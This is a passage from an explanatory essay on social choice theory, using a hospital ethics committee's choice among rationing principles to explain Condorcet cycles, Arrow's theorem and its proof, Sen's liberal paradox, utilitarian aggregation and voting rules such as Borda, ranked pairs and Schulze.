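# Inconsistency in combined moral values and the problem of social choice

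## What it means for combined moral values to be inconsistent

Social choice theory studies how a group turns its members' separate rankings, votes or judgments into one collective decision. One of its oldest findings is that even when every member's ranking is consistent, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. This holds for anything people can rank, including moral principles, so "what most people value" may not describe anything definite.

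Take a hospital with too few doses of a drug. Its ethics committee has three members, who must choose among three principles for giving the doses out:

- A: treat the worst-off patients first.
- B: save the most years of life.
- C: hold a lottery among the patients.

The first member ranks them ABC, from best to worst, the second ranks them BCA, and the third ranks them CAB. Each ranking is understandable. The second member, for instance, most wants to save as many years as possible and, failing that, would rather leave the choice to chance than rely on anyone's opinion of who is worst off. The committee then votes on the principles two at a time.

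| Vote | In favour of the first | In favour of the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Members 1 and 3 | Member 2 | A wins, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 | B wins, 2 to 1 |
| C against A | Members 2 and 3 | Member 1 | C wins, 2 to 1 |

We would expect a single person who put A above B and B above C to put A above C, but two of the three members put C above A. Social choice theorists call this circle of comparisons a cycle. The general phenomenon is Condorcet's paradox, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in 1785. It can also occur in large groups. In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List gives each of the three rankings to a third of a population, so a two-thirds majority supports each comparison in the cycle, however many people there are.

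A profile is the full list of everyone's rankings, here ABC, BCA and CAB. A ranking is transitive if, whenever it places A over B and B over C, it also places A over C. Each member's ranking is transitive, but the majority's comparisons are not. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes, and this profile has none. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one collective ranking or choice.

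Even with only two options and three voters, there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible aggregation rules by List's method of counting, which allows ties as outcomes. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority voting is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, favours neither option, and responds when a voter changes sides (a tie, for example, breaks in the direction of the change). With three or more options, majority voting can produce inconsistent rankings.

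### Disagreement, conflict, cycle and contradiction

People call values "inconsistent" in at least four different situations, and two of the four are harmless from the point of view of aggregation.

People can disagree sharply about a moral question without their combined values being inconsistent. Around 105 CE the Roman Senate debated whether to acquit, banish or execute the freedmen of Afranius Dexter, whom the senators apparently blamed for his death. *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean 2019) reconstructs the debate and finds that it had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. The largest camp favoured acquittal, but no camp had a majority. If, as seems reasonable, those who wanted death preferred banishment to acquittal, and those who wanted acquittal preferred banishment to death, then banishment beats acquittal with the votes of the two harsher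 camps and beats death with the votes of the two milder ones. The Senate did choose banishment, after some manoeuvring on both sides.

A small change to the hospital committee example shows the same thing. If the third member swaps the bottom two places and ranks the principles CBA, then B beats A, B beats C, and C beats A, so the majority has a clear ranking of B, then C, then A. All three members still have different favourites, and the first and third members' rankings are now exact opposites. Every vote still splits two to one, so by that measure there is as much disagreement as before, but the disagreements now fit together differently.

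A value conflict arises within one person when two of their values favour different options in the same case. A doctor may believe both that the worst-off should come first and that years of life matter. She has one dose and two patients, a man of seventy who will die this week without it and a woman of thirty who is less ill but stands to gain forty more years. The first value favours the man and the second favours the woman. She may find the choice agonising and may regret it afterwards, but once she has weighed the two considerations and picked a patient, there is no cycle, because two options cannot form one.

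In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow expected individuals to do this kind of weighing. He distinguished a person's ordering by "tastes", which concern their own consumption, from their ordering by "values", which adds general standards such as equity and includes all of the person's desires. But conflicting values can produce a cycle if a person weighs them badly. Suppose the doctor holds three values, which rank three patients ABC, BCA and CAB, and she decides between each pair of patients by counting how many of her values favour each. She is then in the same position as the committee, with values in place of members.

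A logical contradiction among majority verdicts is a different kind of inconsistency, because it involves statements that people accept or reject instead of options that they rank. Suppose the committee votes on three statements: this patient is the worst off, the worst-off patient should get the dose, and this patient should get the dose. All three members agree that the third statement is true exactly when the first two are both true. The first member accepts all three statements, the second member accepts only the first statement, and the third member accepts only the second statement. By two to one, the committee accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, although no member has contradicted himself.

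### What a cycle does to a decision

In the original profile, whichever principle the hospital adopts, most of the committee would prefer a particular alternative. If it adopts the lottery, members 1 and 2 object because they would both rather save the most years. If it saves the most years, members 1 and 3 object because they would both rather treat the worst-off first. If it treats the worst-off first, members 2 and 3 object because they would both rather hold the lottery. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, sets out the same three objections for three candidates. Since an appeal to the majority can defeat any of the proposals, it cannot justify one.

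The order of voting can also determine the result, as when the chair holds a vote between two principles and then a vote between the winner and the third.

- A against B first: A wins, then loses to C.
- B against C first: B wins, then loses to A.
- C against A first: C wins, then loses to B.

The principle left out of the first vote always wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can get any outcome she wants by choosing the order of votes, even though each is a fair majority vote. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, called it "preposterous" that the order of votes could decide an election. McLean (2019) recounts in *Voting* that Dodgson constructed a case with four candidates in which any of them could win, depending on the order drawn. Arrow pointed out that legislatures work largely by successive pairwise votes. His example, for which he gave no vote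 counts, was the proposals before Congress for federal aid to education, with three options: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

A health service might want to score each principle by how much the public values it and act on the one with the highest score. If s(A) is the score of A, matching the committee's votes requires s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C), which together imply s(A) > s(C). But the third vote requires s(C) > s(A), so no scores can match all three votes. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 match two and reverse the third, and equal scores match none of them. Arrow made the general point, when discussing numerical measures of social welfare, that maximising requires an ordering and that a cycle means there isn't one.

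Some political scientists argue that cyclical majorities are useful because they protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority, as Barbaro and Kurella (2025) note in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*. In the committee, each member is on the winning side in two votes out of three, so nobody always loses. The argument is reasonable for a parliament, where today's losers can hope to win next year with different allies, but it is less helpful to a hospital that has to hand out the doses this afternoon.

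A cycle can also be harmless when another option ranks above it. If every member of the committee preferred a fourth principle to A, B and C, that principle would be the Condorcet winner, and the cycle among the other three would not matter if the hospital needed only one principle. It would matter if the hospital wanted a full order of priority, for example to know which principle to use next when the first leaves two patients tied.

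Combining moral values could mean combining preferences or combining judgments, a distinction McLean draws. Jurors combine judgments, since they all want to find out whether the accused did it, whereas voters in a mass election are not trying to discover an unknown truth. Members of an ethics committee might see their task either way. If they are expressing what they want, a cycle means that the group has no settled preference. If they are trying to work out which principle is right, and the right ranking is itself transitive, a cycle means that at least one of the three majorities is mistaken. Nobody can tell which one from the votes, since all three majorities were the same size. The committee is stuck in both cases, but in the second it has a reason to keep looking for evidence and arguments.

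### Where the problem came from

Ramon Llull, a Catalan mathematician and missionary, proposed in the 1280s that religious communities choose their leaders by comparing every pair of candidates. Condorcet discovered that such comparisons can form a cycle. He published the discovery in 1785 in a large and difficult book on the probability of majority decisions, most of which concerns juries. Its main result, the jury theorem, is that if each juror judges independently and is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any single juror and becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. McLean argues that the jury theorem long obscured Condorcet's discovery of cycles. Condorcet also proposed a way to choose a winner when there is a cycle, but he described it so unclearly that nobody gave a plausible account of it until 1988.

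Dodgson rediscovered the problem in the 1870s, while his Oxford college was arguing over the election of fellows and the design of a belfry. He seems to have worked it out alone. The college library owned the volume containing Jean-Charles de Borda's rival voting scheme and Condorcet's comments on it, but nobody had ever cut the pages. Dodgson introduced the word "cycle" in a pamphlet of 1876. One of his examples has eleven electors and four candidates. In it, a beats d, d beats c, and c beats b, each by six votes to five, but b beats a by seven to four, the widest margin in the cycle.

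His pamphlets had little effect either. The modern subject began with the Scottish economist Duncan Black, who in 1948 published on majority decisions in committees, and with Arrow, whose 1950 paper led to his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* in 1951. Black identified conditions under which majorities cannot cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that earlier writers had studied how particular voting procedures behaved, while Arrow began with properties that a good procedure ought to have and asked which procedures have them. He proved that, for three or more options, no procedure has all the properties on a short and reasonable-looking list.

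### Two questions for the evidence

The three-voter example shows only that some patterns of individual preference would produce a cycle if people held them. As Arrow wrote, "the paradox need not occur". Whether people do hold such preferences is an empirical matter, so the first question is how often combined values actually cycle. Barbaro and Kurella examined surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries and found no robust case, so cycles may hardly ever occur in elections. But the people in those surveys were rating parties and candidates, which they may well see as lying along a line from left to right, and principles for rationing a drug may not fit on a single line.

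The second question is whether one person's values are any more consistent than a group's. Arrow assumed they are by treating individuals as rational, meaning that their rankings are complete and transitive. That premise lets him show that inconsistency can arise from aggregation alone, but it isn't evidence about actual people. If individuals' rankings of hard moral cases are also cyclical, some of the inconsistency in a group's values will have existed before those values were combined.

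## Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Majority voting failed the hospital committee, so the natural next step is to look for a better rule. Arrow proved that none exists if the rule has to meet five conditions, each of which seems reasonable on its own. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as standard, the conditions are:

- Unrestricted profiles: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
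- Transitive collective ranking: the result always ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- Weak Pareto, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everyone else prefers.

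Arrow's theorem is that, for three or more options and a finite group of people, no aggregation rule meets all five.

Independence is the hardest of these to picture. The committee's rankings were ABC, BCA and CAB, so only the first member preferred A to C. Suppose all three members change their minds about B and now rank the options BAC, CAB and BCA. Each member still orders A and C as before, so independence requires the collective order of A and C to stay the same too.

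Someone can fit the technical definition of "dictator" without having any power. The Encyclopedia describes Zelig, a conformist on a committee of three who adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. Zelig is always in the majority, so he counts as the dictator although he only follows. Allowing all profiles excludes this harmless case, because a dictator must then get his way even when everybody else disagrees with him.

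### The proof

A group is decisive over A against B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever every member prefers A to B, whatever anyone else prefers. Weak Pareto makes the group of all people decisive over every pair. The proof shrinks this group until one person is left.

The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over all pairs. Suppose society ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B and everyone outside it prefers B to A. Now take a profile in which every member of the group ranks A first, B second and C third, while everyone outside ranks B above both A and C, with A and C in either order.

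1. The collective ranking puts A above B, because the group gets its way on that pair.
2. It puts B above C, because everyone prefers B to C.
3. It therefore puts A above C, because it is transitive.

We assumed nothing about how the outsiders order A and C. By independence, the collective order of A and C depends only on how people order those two options, so the group is decisive over A against C. A similar profile replaces A instead of B in the original pair. Let the members rank the options CAB, and let everyone outside put both B and C above A. Everyone prefers C to A, and the group is decisive over A against B, so the collective order puts C above B however the outsiders order those two. We can therefore replace either option in a pair with a third, and repeating this shows that the group is decisive over every pair in both directions.

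Next, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts. Let everyone in the first part rank the options ABC, everyone in the second part BCA, and everyone outside the group CAB. These are the three rankings of the hospital committee. The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. There are then two possibilities for A and C:

- If A is above C, the first part has got its way against everyone else, since nobody outside it prefers A to C. By the spreading argument, the first part is decisive over every pair.
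- If A is not above C, then B, which is above C, must also be above A. Only the second part prefers B to A, so the second part is decisive over every pair.

Either way, a smaller group is decisive. We can repeat the step until the group has one member, who is a dictator. The number of people has to be finite because an infinite group could keep shrinking forever. Rules that meet the other conditions exist for infinite populations.

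Arrow gave a different proof in 1950, for two people. Part of it shows why treating disagreements as ties doesn't help. Suppose one person ranks the options ABC, the other ranks them CAB, and the rule declares a tie whenever they disagree. Both prefer A to B, so A ranks above B. They disagree about B and C, so those tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so the rule requires those to tie too, which is a contradiction.

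A single bad profile is enough to disqualify a rule. With three people and three options there are 2,197 profiles, counting those with ties, and a rule that worked on all but one of them would still fail. The theorem therefore shows that every rule of this kind fails on at least one profile. It does not show that such profiles ever arise. The political scientist William Riker and others have taken it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That conclusion needs an extra premise about what people actually prefer. However, the theorem does not require every conceivable profile to be possible, only that people might order some three of the options in any way.

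### Restricting the profiles

In 1950 Arrow thought that unrestricted profiles were the condition to give up. We sometimes know in advance that people will not hold certain rankings. If selfish people are dividing a pie, for example, nobody will prefer a smaller slice.

But knowing this much doesn't always help. Suppose three selfish people have six slices to divide. Proposal A gives them three, one and two slices respectively, B gives them two, three and one, and C gives them one, two and three. The first person ranks the proposals ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB, so majority voting produces the same cycle as in the committee.

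Duncan Black found a restriction that does work, called single-peakedness. A profile is single-peaked if the options lie on one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Suppose the hospital must decide what share of its doses to reserve for the worst-off patients, and five committee members favour 0, 20, 40, 50 and 100 per cent. The members who favour 40, 50 and 100 all prefer 40 to any lower share, because the lower share is further below their favourite. Similarly, the members who favour 0, 20 and 40 all prefer 40 to any higher share. So 40 per cent, the median favourite, wins a majority against every other share and is the Condorcet winner.

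The argument works for any odd number of voters. The median voter and everyone on one side of the median make up more than half the voters, and they all prefer the median voter's favourite to anything on the other side. Black also showed that the rest of the majority ranking is transitive.

Suppose nobody's ranking has ties, and majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The majority for A over B and the majority for B over C must share at least one person, because each contains more than half the voters. That person ranks the options ABC. By the same reasoning, someone ranks them BCA and someone else CAB. Voters whose majorities form such a cycle therefore hold all three of the committee's rankings among them, and across those rankings each option comes first once, second once and last once.

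In the 1960s the economist Amartya Sen generalized this pattern into a condition called value restriction. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The majority ranking is transitive if this condition holds, nobody's ranking has ties, and the number of voters is odd. Single-peaked profiles satisfy the condition because the option in the middle of the three never comes last. Bitterly divided profiles can satisfy it too. If half the committee think a lottery is the best of the three principles and the other half think it is the worst, nobody ranks it second, so there can be no cycle.

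An even number of voters causes a smaller difficulty. If one person ranks the options CAB and another ranks them BCA, A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both people prefer C to A. The economist Hervé Moulin proposed adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking to make the number of voters odd, but someone then has to choose that ranking.

The main drawback of this approach is that it works only for people who happen to have suitable preferences. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the profile ABC, BCA and CAB is not single-peaked on any line. Whichever principle we put in the middle, one member ranks it last. The guarantee also generally disappears when options differ along two dimensions, for instance the share of doses reserved for the worst-off and the age at which patients stop being eligible. Surveys and experiments can test whether real opinions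 come close to fitting on a line and whether discussion moves them closer.

### Giving up independence

Independence forces a rule to ignore much of the information in a profile. In a second committee, two members might have circular preferences, A over B, B over C and C over A, while the third prefers the reverse in each case. This committee would vote two to one for A over B, for B over C and for C over A, just as the original committee did. Counting votes pair by pair therefore gives the same result for three people with consistent preferences as for three people with circular ones. A rule can use the ignored information if it is based on whole rankings, as the Borda count is, which awards points for positions.

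Arrow defended independence with the case of a candidate who dies after the voters have submitted their rankings. He argued that we should cross out the dead candidate's name and choose among the rest by how the voters ranked them. The argument is a good one, but it may support a different condition from the one in the theorem. The Encyclopedia objects that nobody's preferences change when the candidate dies, whereas independence concerns what happens when preferences do change.

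His example of bread and wine is more persuasive. Suppose everyone agrees on a fair division in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers would not then be entitled to more than an equal share of the bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should not affect how the available goods are divided.

But fairness sometimes depends on the information that independence excludes. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, which the Encyclopedia retells, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and the question is whether Bob should give Ann one apple and one orange. Ann wants more fruit and Bob does not want less, so their preferences about the transfer don't settle the question. Whether Ann would rather have Bob's basket than her own seems relevant. If she would,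 there is a case for the transfer, and if both are content with their own baskets, there isn't. But swapping the baskets is a third option, so under independence their preferences about it can't affect how the rule ranks the transfer against no transfer.

The political theorist Gerry Mackie makes a related complaint about the word "irrelevant". In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have been absurd to let the ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. It's less absurd to let it depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

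The strongest practical argument for independence is that rules without it encourage strategic voting. Under the Borda count, a voter who wants A to beat B can help A by ranking B last, even below options the voter likes less that have no chance of winning. An ethics committee whose members trust each other might accept that risk, but a public consultation with organised campaigns on each side probably shouldn't.

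### Accepting a weaker collective ranking

The economist James Buchanan asked in 1954 why we should expect a group to have a transitive ranking, since a group is not a person. Arrow later replied that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path taken to it. This matters in the case of the hospital committee, where the chair could get any result by choosing the order of votes.

Path independence needs slightly less than full transitivity, since it is enough for strict preference to be transitive even when ties are not. Sen showed in 1969 that some rules meet this weaker requirement together with all of Arrow's other conditions. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every such rule creates an oligarchy, a group whose unanimous strict preference always prevails and whose members can each prevent the collective ranking from going strictly against them. Gibbard called these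 "liberum veto" oligarchies, after the right of any single deputy in the old Polish parliament to block its decisions.

Suppose members 1 and 2 of the hospital committee are the oligarchs. Member 1 ranks the principles ABC, and member 2 ranks them BCA. Both prefer B to C, so B is above C, whatever member 3 thinks. They disagree about how A compares with B and with C, so A ties with both, even though B is above C. Member 3 has no influence on any comparison where the other two have strict preferences.

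If we make all three members oligarchs, nobody is left out, but the three don't all agree on any pair of principles, so every principle ties with every other. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, and it is the only kind that never has a deadlock between oligarchs.

An even weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. Supermajority rules can meet it. Suppose there are three options, and one ranks above another only if more than two-thirds of the voters prefer it. A cycle would need more than two-thirds to prefer A to B, more than two-thirds B to C, and more than two-thirds C to A. Each of those groups leaves out less than a third of the voters, so at least one voter would belong to all three and have cyclic preferences, which no individual ranking allows. The same argument works for k options if the threshold is more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. With ten options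 the threshold is more than 90 per cent, so a tenth of the voters can block any change. On a committee of three choosing among three options, all the members must agree, so each has a veto.

Another possibility is to let the collective ranking leave some pairs uncompared, instead of calling them ties. *Arrovian Juntas* studies rules of this kind that respect unanimity and independence. Even then, one of its theorems identifies a unique core group whose members each hold a veto. In a hospital, a veto gives real power because doses must be allocated even while the members disagree. If the existing policy stays in force until they agree, any member who likes it can keep it by refusing to agree to a change.

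### Adding up utilities

So far the committee's members have only said which principles they prefer, and never by how much. Suppose we could measure how good each member thinks each principle is, on a scale that means the same thing for everyone:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Member 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 13 |

The members' rankings are still ABC, BCA and CAB, but the totals give a clear order of A, then B, then C. Totals cannot form a cycle, since each option's total is a single number. The order of two options also depends only on people's scores for those two, so adding scores satisfies a version of independence. Two of the three members still prefer C to A, but A has the higher total because member 1's preference for A over C is much stronger than their preference for C.

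The requirement that a number "means the same thing for everyone" is essential. Suppose we double all of member 2's numbers to 0, 20 and 6. Member 2's ranking stays the same, and so does the size of the gap between B and C relative to the gap between C and A. But the totals become 18, 26 and 16, and B wins. Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's result if we cannot also compare those strengths across people.

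The comparisons do not have to be exact. If we know only that member 2's numbers should get between 0.6 and 1.1 times their weight in the table, every weight in that range gives the order A, B, C. Sen also developed this idea of partial comparability, which lies between exact comparison and no comparison at all.

John Harsanyi offered a famous argument for adding utilities in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries obey expected utility theory, meaning that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average. He assumed the same about the collective preferences, and he assumed that the collective preferences respect unanimity. It follows that the collective utility W is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

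W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, respect for unanimity requires the group to be indifferent too, so W can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each person the average of their utilities from the two, and it must also give the group the average of the group's two utilities. A function that always turns averages into averages is a weighted sum, apart from a constant that does not affect the ranking.

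Harsanyi thought this result told us less about the nature of morality than his earlier theorem about an impartial observer, who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone. But he claimed that the result's philosophical assumptions were "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists first acclaimed both theorems as pathbreaking, and Sen later criticised them as hardly relevant to social ethics. One problem is that Harsanyi's utilities summarise choices among lotteries. A cautious person and a bold one can have very different utility functions and still benefit equally from a dose of medicine, so it isn't obvious that the sum of these utilities measures people's total good.

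Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that the theorem allows some people's utilities to count for more than others', although Harsanyi argued separately for a plain average. Even equal weights mean little until we fix the scale of each person's utility, because doubling someone's utility numbers and halving their weight leaves the result unchanged. Choosing the weights therefore involves comparing utilities between people, and the theorem's assumptions don't supply that comparison.

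The hospital's third principle leads to a different problem, which the economist Peter Diamond raised against Harsanyi in 1967. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose and the group is indifferent about which patient gets it. Expected utility theory then requires the group to be indifferent between giving the dose to the first patient and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, which gives them a reason to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions for groups, even if they accept it for individuals.

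Despite these problems, many social choice theorists think that richer information is the best way out. Bossert, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Political Economy*, calls it the most promising escape from Arrow's result. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) included the assessment of inequality and poverty in the work of social choice theory, and both are hard to assess with rankings alone. Suppose Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and we consider taking a little from Peter to give to Paul. Paul is in favour and Peter is against. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favour the transfer and Peter would still oppose it. In a society of these two, the spreading argument in Arrow's proof implies that a rule that sides with Paul in the first case must also side with him in the second.

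The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen said that without comparisons between people, we can draw no interesting conclusions about inequality. The hospital's first principle, treating the worst-off first, already requires comparing how badly off people are, while adding utilities requires comparing how much they gain or lose. Sen's framework allows both kinds of comparison, and each can support a transitive ranking.

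People can also give more information without giving numbers. If they grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, we can rank the options by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everybody. If one person's "acceptable" is another's "excellent", we still face the problem of comparing people, though in a milder form.

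### Moral judgments and strength of conviction

Arrow intended his theorem to apply to values, which include a person's standards of equity, though economists often apply it to tastes. He did not think we could sharply separate the two, because someone who enjoys the sight of a neighbour's well-kept lawn has a feeling much like the pleasure of owning one. He also refused to exclude preferences merely because they concern other people's affairs. His examples were a person's dislike of factory smoke on his own land and his extreme distaste for the existence of "heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would ignore the second when making policy, but Arrow insisted that ignoring it is itself a value judgment.

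Unrestricted profiles could be less realistic for moral values than for tastes, because people in one society may share moral norms even when their interests conflict. Arrow hoped for such agreement in 1950, when he concluded that a satisfactory social ranking requires people to hold sufficiently similar ethical norms. But moral values may also vary more than tastes. We can assume that a selfish person wants more pie, but we can't make a similar assumption about how someone will rank three principles for rationing a drug.

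If the committee is trying to discover which principle is right, the case for transitivity becomes stronger and the case for independence becomes weaker. Buchanan's complaint that a group is not a person no longer applies, because the ranking the committee wants to discover is transitive whoever is looking for it. And if members' opinions are evidence, the committee has no reason to discard any of them. How members compare A with B and B with C may be evidence about A and C, especially if the direct vote on A and C was close.

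The philosopher Susan Hurley has argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to one person weighing several moral values. A committee member could have ranked the same options differently, but a value such as saving the most years of life allows only one ranking of them. It therefore makes little sense to demand that a method for combining values work for every conceivable ranking. Other theorists have proved versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile (one fixed set of rankings), but these require the method to ignore what the options are and depend only on the pattern of support. Someone weighing moral values has good reason to reject that requirement.

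The hardest question is whether we can compare the strength of moral conviction across people, which we must do to add it up. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, which he described as a magnitude in that person's mind, to another's. Yet we often judge that one colleague cares more about an issue than another does. A member who would resign over the lottery seems to feel more strongly than one who shrugs and votes against it.

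We might try to make such judgments precise by asking each member how many years of patients' lives they would let the hospital lose to follow their preferred principle. Everyone would then answer in the same unit. But part of what the members disagree about is how much a year of life matters morally, and those who think it matters less will give larger numbers.

Another method is to give everyone the same range, from 0 for their worst option to 10 for their best, as the table above does. This treats people equally in one sense, but it assumes that the mildest member and the most fervent have equally strong convictions, when whether they do is what we wanted to find out. And if someone proposes a fourth principle that everybody puts at 0, the differences among the other three shrink by different amounts for different people, so an option that nobody wants could change the order of A and B.

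Even if we could measure strength of conviction perfectly, we would still have to decide whether it should count. We have a reason to give more weight to a patient in greater pain, because the patient is the one who suffers it. A committee member's fervour doesn't affect the patients in that way, and counting it would reward zeal. One objection is that if we ignore intensity, a bare majority with hardly any opinion could override a minority for whom the matter is a question of conscience. I think this is a fair objection, but it supports protecting consciences more than it supports adding convictions together. Comparisons of welfare are rough, but they rest on facts about illness, hunger and length of life. Comparisons of conviction have much less to rest on, so adding utilities is a more convincing way to choose between outcomes for patients than between moral principles.

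### Rights can create a cycle without a vote

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began from the idea that people should be free to decide certain things for themselves. For example, society should let you have pink walls if you prefer them to white, even if most people would like your walls to be white. Sen stated this idea in a very weak form, requiring only that at least two people each have at least one pair of options, differing only in some personal matter, for which their own preference decides the collective order. He proved that no rule can guarantee this, respect unanimous preferences, and avoid cycles for every possible profile.

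Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a lewd man. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would educate him. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he would consider a waste.

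- Nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it, because the prude has the right to decide what he reads.
- The prude reading it ranks above the lewd man reading it, because both of them prefer that.
- The lewd man reading it ranks above nobody reading it, because the lewd man has the right to decide what he reads.

This is a cycle, and it arises without majority voting, Arrow's full requirement of transitivity, or a general condition of independence. Replacing majority rule with rights and unanimity therefore doesn't eliminate inconsistency.

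Some critics try to avoid the paradox by changing Sen's account of rights, for example by letting people give up their rights by agreement. Both men would rather the prude read the book than the lewd man, so they could sign a contract under which only the prude reads it. This breaks the cycle, but somebody would then have to check what the prude does with the book in private, which would itself intrude on his liberty.

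Changing the concept of freedom does not obviously help. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican account, on which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* that this account faces a version of the same paradox, and that restricting the profiles is not an easy escape for republicans. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that individual rights can still clash with unanimity when people understand the same events in different ways, although there had been hope that such differences might soften the conflict.

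Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on the rule than on people respecting each other's personal choices. If neither man cared what the other read, they would no longer agree that the prude should have the book. The lewd man would read it, the prude would not, and there would be no cycle. This advice is sensible for personal matters such as which novels to read or what colour to paint the walls, but it is harder for an ethics committee to follow, because its members' job is to form opinions about what happens to other people.

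## Voting rules that give an answer when there is a cycle

Arrow's theorem does not stop a hospital from using a rule that always names a winner. Such rules exist, and most of them give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the hospital puts its three principles (A, treat the worst-off first; B, save the most years of life; C, hold a lottery among the patients) to a panel of 100 people:

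| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | ABC |
| 35 | BCA |
| 25 | CAB |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 65 to 35. The first and second groups prefer B to C, so B beats C by 75 to 25. The second and third groups prefer C to A, so C beats A by 60 to 40.

This is the same cycle the committee had. On the committee, one person held each ranking, so the three principles were in symmetrical positions, and any rule that treats all people and all options equally had to declare a tie. The panel's groups differ in size, and a rule can use those differences to choose a winner.

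Plurality voting counts only first choices. A has 40, B has 35 and C has 25, so A wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each person's next choice. Here it eliminates C, whose 25 votes go to A, and A beats B by 65 to 35. Both rules choose A even though a majority of 60 people prefers C to A. Plurality doesn't use rankings below first place, and instant runoff eliminates C before comparing it with A.

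### Average position

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place:

- A: 40 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 105
- B: 35 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 110
- C: 25 × 2 + 35 × 1 = 85

B wins, although 65 people prefer A to B. Those 65 all rank A one place above B, which gives A 65 points over B in the count. The other 35 rank B two places above A, with C in between, which gives B 70 points over A. When people hold only these three rankings, more than two-thirds of them must prefer A to B for A to finish above B.

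The economist Eric Maskin (2024) defends this way of counting in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. He argues that someone who ranks C between B and A probably sees a larger gap between B and A than someone who ranks C above or below both. Suppose each person's feelings about the three options can be written as three numbers, and an observer has no advance reason to expect any option's number to be higher than another's. The gap between the highest and lowest numbers includes the gap between any two neighbours, so on average it is larger. Rankings then carry some information about how strong people's preferences are, even though nobody has stated this directly.

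Maskin replaces Arrow's independence with a weaker condition. The collective order of two options may depend only on how each person orders them and how many other options each person ranks between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition along with several milder ones, such as treating people and options equally. His proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups.

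If Maskin is right, a cycle needs no special treatment. Head-to-head votes throw away information about strength, and average positions recover some of it.

### Overruling the weakest majority

Another family of rules uses the head-to-head results but sets one of them aside. Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, accepts the majorities from largest to smallest. It accepts B over C, with 75 votes, and then A over B, with 65. It skips C over A, with 60, because that would complete a cycle, so the final ranking is ABC.

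The Schulze method compares chains of majorities, and a chain is as strong as its weakest link. A has no direct majority over C, but the chain from A to B to C has links of 65 and 75, so its strength is 65. C's direct majority over A is only 60, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because its direct majority of 65 is stronger than the chain from B to C to A, whose weaker link is 60. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) gives an example with a wider gap, in which an option loses a head-to-head vote of strength 4 but still ranks above its opponent because a chain of strength 10 leads from it to that opponent.

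Minimax chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A loses to C by 20 votes, B loses to A by 30, and C loses to B by 50, so A wins again.

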